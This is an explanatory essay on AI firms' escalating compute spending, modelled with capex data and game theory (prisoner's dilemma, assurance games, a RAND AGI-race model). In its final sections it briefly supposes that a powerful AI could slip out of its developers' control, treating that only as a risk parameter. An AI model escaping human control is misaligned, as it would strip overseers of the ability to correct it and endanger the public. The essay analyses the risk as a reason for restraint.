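# Competitive investment in compute by AI firms under uncertain returns

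## What are AI firms buying, and what do they not know about the return?

Compute is the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI systems. A few technology firms buy most of it, and their combined spending has more than tripled since 2024. They are spending before anyone knows how much profit AI will generate or which firms will earn it.

Economists modeled such situations long before AI. In an arms race, each side buys weapons because the other does. In a patent race, firms pay for research and the first to finish takes the patent. Contest theory covers any competition in which everyone spends money or effort but only the winners get a reward, and the theory of investment under uncertainty deals with when a firm should commit money that it cannot get back. Some of these models predict that AI firms will spend heavily, and others predict that they will wait or give up. Which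 model fits depends on what the firms are buying, how easily they could back out, and what they believe about the payoff. Applying the arms-race models to AI firms also takes some care, because scholars wrote most of them for states, which do not usually rent weapons to their rivals or go out of business. AI firms do rent compute to competitors, and they can fail.

### How much the firms spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and servers. Five American companies account for most AI capex: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the figures for 2022 to 2025 from company accounts, uses forecasts by management or analysts for 2026, and gives its own estimates for 2027. Most of the firms have since raised their plans.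 For every firm but Oracle, the October column below gives the guidance that *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled after the autumn earnings reports. Oracle's entry is the $70 billion that its finance chief affirmed for the fiscal year ending in May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours*.

| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October | 2027, estimate |
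|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 70 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 790–810 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by half in 2024 and by 69% in 2025. Based on the October guidance, it will slightly more than double in 2026. The five firms spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Wachter and Wachter compare the boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s by measuring investment as a share of US GDP. Telecommunications investment reached about 1.5%,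 while the five firms' spending was 1.2% in 2025, and they forecast 2.4% for 2026. The ratios for the five firms are somewhat high because they compare worldwide spending with US GDP.

The rows in the table are not fully comparable. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for fiscal years ending in June, and Oracle's are for years ending in May. Meta includes part of its lease payments and others do not. Some of the spending also has little to do with AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery, and about $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to AWS, its cloud business. The table also leaves out some large builders. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, though some of that may be for its rocket business.

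No firm has issued a formal spending figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter based their estimate of $1,090 billion on signed contracts, lease commitments and capacity targets. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Amazon's management expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet's expects a significant increase. Such forecasts have mostly been too low, and a Barron's analysis carried by Mint found analysts revising them upward at historic rates. Between January and October 2026, guidance for the four largest spenders rose from a little over $640 billion to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft made the only recent cut, of $5 billion, which it attributed to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

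Alphabet reported that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centers.

### Who builds and who rents

An AI lab is a firm that develops frontier AI models, whether or not it owns the compute. A cloud company owns data centers and rents out compute; the press calls the largest ones hyperscalers. Alphabet is both, while Meta is a lab that builds data centers largely for its own products. OpenAI and Anthropic are labs that rent much of their compute, so much of the investment that serves them appears in other firms' accounts. For example, Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon is based partly on commitments by OpenAI to take two gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to take five.

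When an AI lab rents computing capacity, the cloud company pays for the data centers upfront, and Oracle's deal with OpenAI is the clearest example. CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive* reports that OpenAI's contracts added hundreds of billions of dollars to Oracle's order backlog, and that Oracle has relied heavily on debt and stock sales to build and equip the data centers. OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover that cost over many years, but if OpenAI cannot pay, Oracle will still have the debt and the data centers and will have to find another tenant. OpenAI is losing money, and Oracle has less other revenue to fall back on than Amazon or Microsoft.

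Oracle has been shifting part of that burden back to its customers. They prepaid about $11.4 billion, or roughly 40%, of the $28.5 billion in capex that Oracle reported for the quarter to August 2026 (ServerNews, *Oracle поставила более 300 тыс. GPU*). Some customers also bring their own chips, which Oracle's capex doesn't include. Oracle (2026) told investors in October that it expects these arrangements, along with credit from its vendors, to reduce the cash it needs up front.

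In other deals, the risk falls on a company that is neither landlord nor tenant. Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet has to pay if the tenants of those buildings stop paying. Meta, by contrast, has taken a 20% stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings.

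Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda sell computing capacity to the tech giants under service contracts. The giants book the payments as running costs, and only the smaller companies record capex. Capex therefore shows which companies paid for the hardware, but it is a poor guide to whose demand the hardware was bought to meet.

The difference matters for every model of the race because labs and cloud companies stand to gain and lose different things. A lab's owners profit if its AI model wins, while a cloud company collects rent from its customers. If it has many customers, it has little stake in which one wins, as long as enough of them can pay. Oracle's position is closer to a lab's because so much of its backlog comes from one customer.

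### Why the spending is hard to undo

Building too many data centers is an expensive mistake because time, contracts and the chips themselves prevent a firm from selling them the next year for what it paid.

Capacity arrives years after the decision to build it. Meta's lease payments begin in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates through fiscal 2031. Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion backlog to become sales within 36 months. A firm deciding in 2026 is betting on demand at the end of the decade. If it is short of compute in 2028, it cannot build more in time to fix the shortage that year.

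Much of the money is also already under contract. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, electricity and video rights, plus $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not begun. Its total is nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of such commitments at the five firms, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Meta accounts for over $800 billion, nearly half of it for leases that have not begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years. Bloomberg's total includes some items unrelated to AI, such as consumer hardware and content licenses, and excludes existing leases and debt. Firms can sometimes renegotiate or buy their way out of a contract, but the commitments total about four times the five firms' capex for 2026, so a board that wanted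 to stop would already have agreed to a large part of the next few years' spending.

Chips lose value quickly. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers and networking equipment over six years and that of its data centers over seven to 40. On the six-year schedule, one quarter's purchases of servers and networking equipment, a little over $30 billion, add more than $5 billion a year to its costs until 2032. Six years is an accounting estimate, and a working chip can become uneconomic sooner if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity.

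The second-hand market also doesn't offer much protection against a fall in demand across the industry. AI accelerators, the specialized chips that fill these buildings, have few other uses that would justify their price, so the natural buyers are other AI firms, which would be cutting back at the same time. In the spring of 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo observed in *Three theses on AI value capture* that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips. This suggests that a firm that overestimates its own needs can find other users for its chips while compute is scarce, but not that it could do so when demand falls for all firms together.

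Firms still have some freedom to adjust. A cloud company can give one tenant's capacity to another, and a lab that falls behind can rent out its machines. Firms can also stop signing new contracts, and Oracle has announced that its capital spending will peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then decline.

### How large is the prize, when does it arrive and how long does it last?

The prize is the present value of the profits that go to whoever leads the market. Suppose that the leader earns a profit of π a year, that the profits start after a delay of *d* years and last for *T* years, and that investors discount future money at a rate of *r* a year. The prize is then

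*V* = π × (1 + *r*)^(−*d*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)] / *r*

and a firm that expects a share *s* of it, and spends *x* in the attempt, has an expected payoff of *sV* − *x*. If only one firm can win, *s* is its chance of being that firm. AI firms are unsure of four of these quantities at once: the size of the profit (π), its division (*s*), how long a lead lasts (*T*) and when the profit arrives (*d*).

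An invented example, with a discount rate of 10% and a leader earning $100 billion a year in profit, shows how much each of these inputs matters. If the profit starts at once and lasts ten years, it is worth $614 billion today. If rivals catch up after two years, it is worth $174 billion. If it lasts ten years but starts five years late, it is worth $381 billion. A firm that expects a fifth of the $614 billion should spend no more than $123 billion on winning it. Because all these inputs are uncertain, one sensible firm could budget several times as much as another.

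Informed people disagree widely about how large AI's economic effect will be. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labor and capital) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. At the other end, they cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who envisions infrastructure spending of several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. In their own scenarios, inferred from the firms' investment plans, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy in 2030.

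None of these numbers is a forecast of profit, and it is uncertain how much of AI's value sellers will capture. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI creates great value for its users, but point out that competition among sellers can keep prices below what customers would be willing to pay. They also doubt that smarter models are what most organizations lack. For example, existing models can already help a tax authority catch fraud by comparing declarations and flagging the odd ones. But the authority must justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, which slows it down, and a better model does little about that. The potential return is smaller if much of the economy is like the tax authority, and larger if AI becomes capable enough to reorganize such institutions itself.

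The same friction affects when the profit arrives. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of hospital records, which the United States spent $27 billion digitizing from 2009. More than a decade later, filling them in took up about half of physicians' day. They also cite Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which found AI agents doing a single-digit percentage of the activity in nearly all business functions. Customers have so far been patient. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year. None planned a cut, although many expected to wait years for a payoff. But a firm can revise its budget far more quickly than Meta can end a 30-year lease. Investors seem less patient. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies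 to announce a capex cut within six months.

The sellers expect returns at different times, depending on the business. Oracle expects its operations to cover its capital spending from the second half of fiscal 2028. Amazon believes AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta says its AI agent, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and to profit once revenue reaches scale. In the spring, Anthropic told investors to expect its first quarterly operating profit, around $559 million, followed by losses later in the year.

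A firm can be right about the eventual demand for AI and still lose money on the hardware it bought to meet it, if that demand arrives late. Delay costs more when the asset is a chip, because the chip ages while it sits idle. In another invented example, a firm pays $100 billion for servers that last six years and must earn 10% a year on its money. If customers arrive at once, the servers must bring in about $23 billion a year after running costs. If the servers sit idle for the first year, they must bring in about $29 billion in each of the remaining five years. After two idle years, the figure is about $38 billion in each of the remaining four.

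Firms know just as little about how long a lead will last. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think AI labs are in an old trap for innovators. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, needed rescuing by 1980 because it had put all the revenue from the scanner back into staying ahead of its imitators. In their view, each AI lab must likewise spend what it earns on the next model, because the others will catch up if it keeps the money as profit. Their counterexample is Google's search engine, which stayed ahead of Microsoft's because it improved as more people used it. They think AI labs will find this hard to repeat, since Google already had far more searches to learn from than Microsoft did by 2008, and the gap in scale between today's frontier labs and their followers is much smaller.

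Losing a lead quickly does less harm to a firm that owns compute than to one that owns only a model, because the chips can be used to train another firm's model even if few customers still want the one they originally trained. This could explain why cloud companies keep building without a clear idea of which lab will win, but the advantage lasts only as long as there is demand for the chips.

### Will a few winners take most of the profit?

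A market is winner-take-most if one or a few leaders get nearly all the profit. Search engines are the usual example, while supermarkets don't work this way. Whether AI is such a market matters a good deal to the theory, because the reward for being slightly ahead determines how much a firm should spend to get there.

Fixed costs are one reason to expect the industry to concentrate in a few firms. A lab pays once to train a model, however many customers the model serves. A lab with ten times the customers can spread that cost over ten times the sales, and then undercut its rivals or train a larger model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that pace it rises nearly fourteenfold in three years, and any lab whose revenue or funding grows more slowly has to drop out.

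Feedback may add to the advantage of size. A lab can use its best model to help with research for the next one, so a lab with a better model may also improve faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models how an early lead in AI could reinforce itself. The model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a rival follower in technology quality, breadth of deployment, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better technology leads to wider deployment, which generates experience that improves the technology and earns money that pays for more hardware. The follower's learning from the leader narrows the gap, as does the delay before the leader can turn its earnings into new capital.

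A much simpler model than Sytsma's, with a single gap, shows the logic. Each year, feedback adds a fraction *a* to the gap and imitation removes a fraction *b*. With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the gap grows by 20% a year and doubles in about four years. If *b* is 0.7 instead, the gap shrinks by 20% a year and halves in about three years. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on whether *a* or *b* is larger, and hardly at all on the size of the first lead.

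Nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times over wide ranges of assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even without AI speeding up AI research, because the leader reinvested its earnings. Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting early, while the gap is still small.

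How much of this applies to firms is debatable. The feedback applies in outline, since a lab with more users has more revenue to spend on compute. But the forces that close gaps should be stronger between firms than between economies, because rival labs hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers. A lab that is behind can also raise money from investors who hope it will catch up, so it doesn't have to rely only on its revenue. The model also assumes that advanced AI can replace human labor perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably. The model is best read as a demonstration that lasting dominance is possible and a list of the conditions that dominance would depend on.

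Garicano and Saa-Requejo take the opposite view, and the labs' bet that the best model will capture the value looks wrong to them. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but customers of a language model have no such tie. Their software sends text to the model and gets text back, so they can change supplier by changing a setting. Business customers also keep their own data, and their contracts usually forbid the lab to train on it, which limits how much a model can improve through use. (They allow that coding may be an exception, and they call self-improving AI the extreme case of such feedback.) Competitors can also imitate the leading models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, and many customers would make do with one of these if the leading labs raised their prices far enough. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote,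 MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

That comparison can support either side. A rival at less than a twentieth of the price limits what Anthropic can charge, but customers were paying the higher price in growing numbers. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, after $4.8 billion in the first. Customers probably would not have paid that much more if they had thought the cheap model was nearly as good. Open-weight models therefore do limit prices, but at least in the first half of 2026 that limit was high. How high depends on how far the open models are behind the frontier. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of one of the policy proposals it discusses argues that Chinese open models have been falling further behind on independent tests, and that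 their developers' own results made them look closer than they were. The commenter cites a May 2026 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST of a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. If the open models keep falling further behind, the leading labs can charge more and keep more of the profit.

The leading labs are close to one another, however, and this may matter more than their distance from the open models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reproduce data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, showing that the gaps at the frontier remain small. A customer who insists on a frontier model can therefore still choose among several sellers. Money alone does not seem to be enough to join the leaders, since Garicano and Saa-Requejo also note that Meta and xAI were struggling to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. The frontier in 2026 thus appears to have high barriers to entry and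 stiff competition among a few leaders.

The largest profits may go to the AI labs' suppliers and business customers rather than to the leading labs or their imitators, because competition can be much weaker at one layer of a market than at the next. The labs' suppliers face little competition. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the memory. AI accelerators took 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis projects 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. As long as chip supply is the bottleneck, much of what the labs earn goes to the companies that control it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also expect large gains for the businesses that reorganize their work around AI.

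Cloud companies sit in between, and so far several of them are growing quickly. In the latest reported quarters, Microsoft's Azure revenue rose by 48% and Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue by 121%, while Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. This shared growth is evidence against a single winner in the cloud. But it is weak evidence about which companies would survive a glut, because in a general shortage anyone with capacity to rent can find a tenant.

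On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that the market will stay divided among several firms for now, but it cannot settle whether that will last. The strongest reason to expect concentration is feedback from AI-assisted research, in which a firm uses its AI to develop better AI. If that feedback becomes powerful, it could concentrate the market faster than past market shares would suggest. A firm that assigns even a modest probability to this has a reason to spend now, while the gaps between firms are small.

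### The terms of the game

A firm's share of the prize depends on both its own spending and its rivals', so it cannot work out the right budget without considering what they will spend. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other in this way, and a few of its terms appear in every model of the race.

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, here usually a firm deciding how much compute to build or rent. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a player after costs. When the outcome is uncertain, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

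A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Microsoft were sure that Amazon would build ten data centers, its best response might be to build ten, two, or none, depending on how the two firms would divide the market.

A *dominant strategy* is a best response to anything the other players might do, so a player with one does not need to guess its rivals' plans.

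A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and a game can have more than one. Two firms may be in equilibrium when both build as fast as they can or, under different payoffs, when both hold back.

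## Is the spending race a prisoner's dilemma?

Commentators often call the AI spending race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by spending heavily whatever its rivals do, yet all the firms would be better off if they all held back. But firms would also spend heavily if each built only because it expected the others to, or if there were enough paying customers for everything they built. Which explanation is right matters for any attempt to slow the race. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a firm builds even if it trusts its rivals to hold back. A firm that builds only because others do would stop if it trusted them to stop too, and a firm with plenty of customers would not want to stop at all.

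### Who makes the claim

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, written by David Cahn in 2024, makes an early version of the argument. Cahn imagines a firm that has no competitors and is certain AI will transform the world as much as the internet did. It would wait for some revenue, see how its liquid cooling performed, and put new power plants in the right places before committing to years of construction. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, in Cahn's view, because they are defending their positions in a cloud market then worth $250 billion, and each escalation by one gives the others a reason to match it. Land, power and labor are also scarce, so a rival may take whatever a firm leaves. Cahn calls this an arms race and "game theoretic", but doesn't describe it as a prisoner's dilemma.

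Other writers do call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Semler (2026), in *Ricardo Semler on the prisoner's dilemma on data centers*, applies the term to data centers that could be obsolete within a few years. According to 龙's *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, the investment firm Cornell Capital Group argues that a giant will dominate the market if it bets heavily on AI and its rivals don't, but may not survive if it stays out while they invest. Cornell Capital concludes that aggressive investment is each firm's rational strategy whatever the others choose. Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger’s dilemma*, describes the same choice for chief executives, who can invest aggressively now or wait for clearer returns and risk falling behind on capacity, talent and customers.

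On an earnings call in July 2024, a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us", according to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 earnings transcript* (2024). He added that if Alphabet did build too much, it could use the infrastructure across its other businesses and work through the excess.

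Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* collects similar remarks, some lightly edited. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He said a firm that planned for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in five years would be out of position if it became possible in three. In October 2026, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

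Dario Amodei of Anthropic sounded less sure in December 2025. Anthropic has to order compute a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. If it orders too little, it must send customers to its competitors, and if it orders far too much, it could go bankrupt. His position differs partly because Pichai and Zuckerberg run firms with large advertising businesses that can absorb a mistake, while Anthropic has less to fall back on. Zuckerberg also told shareholders in May 2026 that Meta could sell cloud capacity if it overbuilt, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?*.

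### What makes a game a prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both get heavier sentences than if both had stayed silent.

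Now suppose that two firms can each hold, meaning that they add no compute, or build. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if each firm ranks the four possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. It builds and its rival holds.
2. Both hold.
3. Both build.
4. It holds and its rival builds.

The executives fear holding back while others build, which supports the bottom of this ranking. Cahn's example of a firm without competitors supports the middle. If the firms could act as one, they would build more slowly, so they would presumably all be better off if they all held back. But neither argument shows that a firm would rather build alone than hold back along with its rivals. If it wouldn't, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that was confident its rivals would hold back would do so too.

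Cornell Capital considers the case in which a single firm builds, but argues only that this firm would come to dominate the market. That doesn't show the firm would gain by building, because dominance might cost more than it was worth.

### An invented example with two firms

Whether the spending race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the firms believe about the market, as an invented example shows. Two firms each decide once whether to hold or build, without knowing the other's choice. Building costs $40 billion. Neither firm knows whether the market will be winner-take-most, and both think the probability that it will be is *p*.

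- If it is winner-take-most, a firm that builds alone earns 160 and a firm that holds alone earns nothing. If both make the same choice, each expects 100.
- If it isn't, each firm earns 100 whatever the two of them do.

A lopsided market is worth 160 in total, rather than 200, because buyers distrust a sole supplier and buy less from it.

If both firms hold, each expects 100. If both build, each expects 100 − 40 = 60. If only one builds, the builder expects 160*p* + 100(1 − *p*) − 40 = 60 + 60*p*, and the other firm expects 100(1 − *p*). The tables give these payoffs for three values of *p*, with firm A's payoff first in each cell.

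| *p* = 0.2 | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 80, 72 |
| **A builds** | 72, 80 | 60, 60 |

| *p* = 0.5 | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 50, 90 |
| **A builds** | 90, 50 | 60, 60 |

| *p* = 0.8 | B holds | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 100, 100 | 20, 108 |
| **A builds** | 108, 20 | 60, 60 |

When *p* is 0.2, holding is a dominant strategy. Firm A gets 100 instead of 72 if B holds, and 80 instead of 60 if B builds.

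When *p* is 0.5, A's best choice is to match B. A prefers to hold if B holds (100 against 90) and to build if B builds (60 against 50). This is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other. It has two equilibria, one where both firms hold and one where both build, and both firms prefer the first.

When *p* is 0.8, A does better by building, both if B doesn't build (108 against 100) and if B does (60 against 20). The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get 60 each, although they would get 100 each if neither built.

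If its rival builds, a firm does better by building when 60 is more than 100 − 100*p*, which is true when *p* is above 0.4. If its rival holds, the firm does better by building when 60 + 60*p* is more than 100, which is true when *p* is above 2/3. So holding dominates when *p* is below 0.4, the firms are in an assurance game when *p* is between 0.4 and 2/3, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is above 2/3. A change in the firms' beliefs about the market can therefore change which game they are playing, even if the cost of building and the possible rewards stay the same.

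In this example, the assurance game exists only because the firms don't know whether the market will be shared or winner-take-most. If they knew it would be shared (*p* = 0), holding would dominate, and if they knew it would be winner-take-most (*p* = 1), they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Better information could therefore start a race as well as stop one. Two firms holding at *p* = 0.5 would both build if they learned that the winner would take most of the profit.

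The assurance game also depends on the buyers' distrust. In a winner-take-most market, getting ahead raises a firm's earnings by 60, from 100 to 160, while falling behind costs it 100. So for some values of *p*, a firm would build to avoid falling behind but not to get ahead. Without that distrust, a lone builder would earn the full 200, both thresholds would be 0.4, and there would be no such values of *p*.

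Pichai's remark fits the assurance game just as well as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and A expects B to build. A wastes 40 if it builds and the market turns out to be shared, and gives up 60 if it holds and the market turns out to be winner-take-most. A's managers could honestly call underinvesting the greater risk and still prefer to hold if they expected B to hold too.

In the assurance range, A should hold if it thinks the probability that B will hold is at least 2.5 − 1/*p*. This threshold rises from 50% when *p* is 0.5 to 83% when *p* is 0.6. As winner-take-most becomes more likely, less mistrust is needed to start a race that neither firm wants.

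### When firms disagree about the market

Real firms may disagree about *p*. Suppose that A puts it at 0.8 and B at 0.5, and that each knows the other's view. A builds regardless of what B does. B would hold if A did, but it knows A will build, so it builds too, expecting 60 from building instead of 50 from holding. A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, while B thinks it is in an assurance game. An outsider who saw only that both firms were building could not tell which firm held which view.

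B would hold if it believed A's promise to hold. A would take the same promise from B as a chance to get ahead, and would build anyway unless something else, such as the prospect of dealing with B again, deterred it.

If B instead puts *p* at 0.2, B holds even though A builds. A then expects 108 and B expects 80, and neither regrets its choice. One firm's optimism can lead a rival to build if the rival is undecided about the market, but not if it is confident the market will be shared.

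### RAND's race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is the best-developed version of the claim, and it models a race between countries. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The model assumes that governments guide what the firms in each country do, so applying its results to competing firms goes beyond what it covers.

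Two countries choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one will develop AGI. That country, the first mover, gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which represents dangers such as the misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or war between great powers.

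| Expected payoff to a country | Other country: baseline | Other country: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the other country accelerates, a country should always do the same when *A* is larger than *B*. It will bear *c* anyway, and accelerating improves its chance of being first, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating gains the same amount but brings on the cost *c*. The result depends on which is larger:

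- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to accelerate.
- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*, there are two equilibria. Both countries can accelerate or both can keep to the baseline, and they prefer the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it is also an assurance game.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the advantage from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone has an expected value of 74, compared with 60 if neither accelerates, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, the expected value of accelerating alone is only 54, and restraint is stable as long as each country expects the other to hold back too.

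The formula helps identify what would weaken the dilemma for AI firms. If followers can quickly catch up with the leader, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect, the gap between *A* and *B* is small. If outspending a rival does little to improve a firm's chances, *x* is close to one half. In either case, a firm gains little by accelerating.

The cost is harder to apply to firms. In the RAND model, *c* falls on both sides as soon as either accelerates, so a country saves nothing by holding back while its rival races. But a firm that doesn't build a data center saves the price of building it. Suppose that each side that accelerates also pays a private cost *k*. Accelerating is then worthwhile against a rival that accelerates only if the advantage is more than *k*, and against a rival that doesn't only if it is more than *k* + *c*. This gives the same three games as the two-firm example. Restraint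 dominates if the advantage is below *k*, the players are in an assurance game if it is between *k* and *k* + *c*, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is above *k* + *c*. The RAND model leaves out the private cost, so it rules out a player that gives up the race because it is too expensive.

Abraham and colleagues also consider what each side earns before AGI arrives. In one version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through a series of rounds, in each of which AGI arrives with probability *h*. Each earns *C* in every round without AGI if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. Restraint is then an equilibrium if

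[*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

With the same invented numbers, but *c* at 30 and *h* at 0.2, the left side is 0.25 × (24 − 30) = −1.5. Restraint therefore fails if the lone accelerator earns over 1.5 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, which is a small margin next to a prize of 100. The margin matters for AI firms because new compute earns rent and subscription revenue long before anyone wins the race, so a firm may have good reason to build even if the final prize alone would not justify it.

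The model is also limited to two players, while several firms are building at once, and it assumes that both players judge the benefits and risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that different perceptions could change the players' strategies. The two-firm example shows that such differences could also put the players in different games.

### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They too write about states. They dispute the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They accept for the sake of argument that it would give this advantage, and try to show that this makes racing a bad idea.

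If superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear power's defenses, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of something that strong would be a catastrophe for the state that built it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, and would race only if it expected the other to.

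Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that cooperates alone gets 0. (Their table matches the game they describe only if the second player's payoff is read first.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. This is much less than the 50% that firm A needed at *p* = 0.5, because avoiding the race brings a much larger gain here. Katzke and Futerman make the same point more generally. The more both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back, so checks on compliance can be far from perfect.

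A state may still race if it trusts its rival too little. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, although it would gladly give up the project if it were sure China would too.

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game that Abraham and colleagues get when *c* is large, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The main question is how large the shared danger, *c*, is compared with the advantage of being first, *A*. Abraham and colleagues leave this open and treat *c* as independent of *A*. Katzke and Futerman think the two rise together, because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for can also make the race disastrous.

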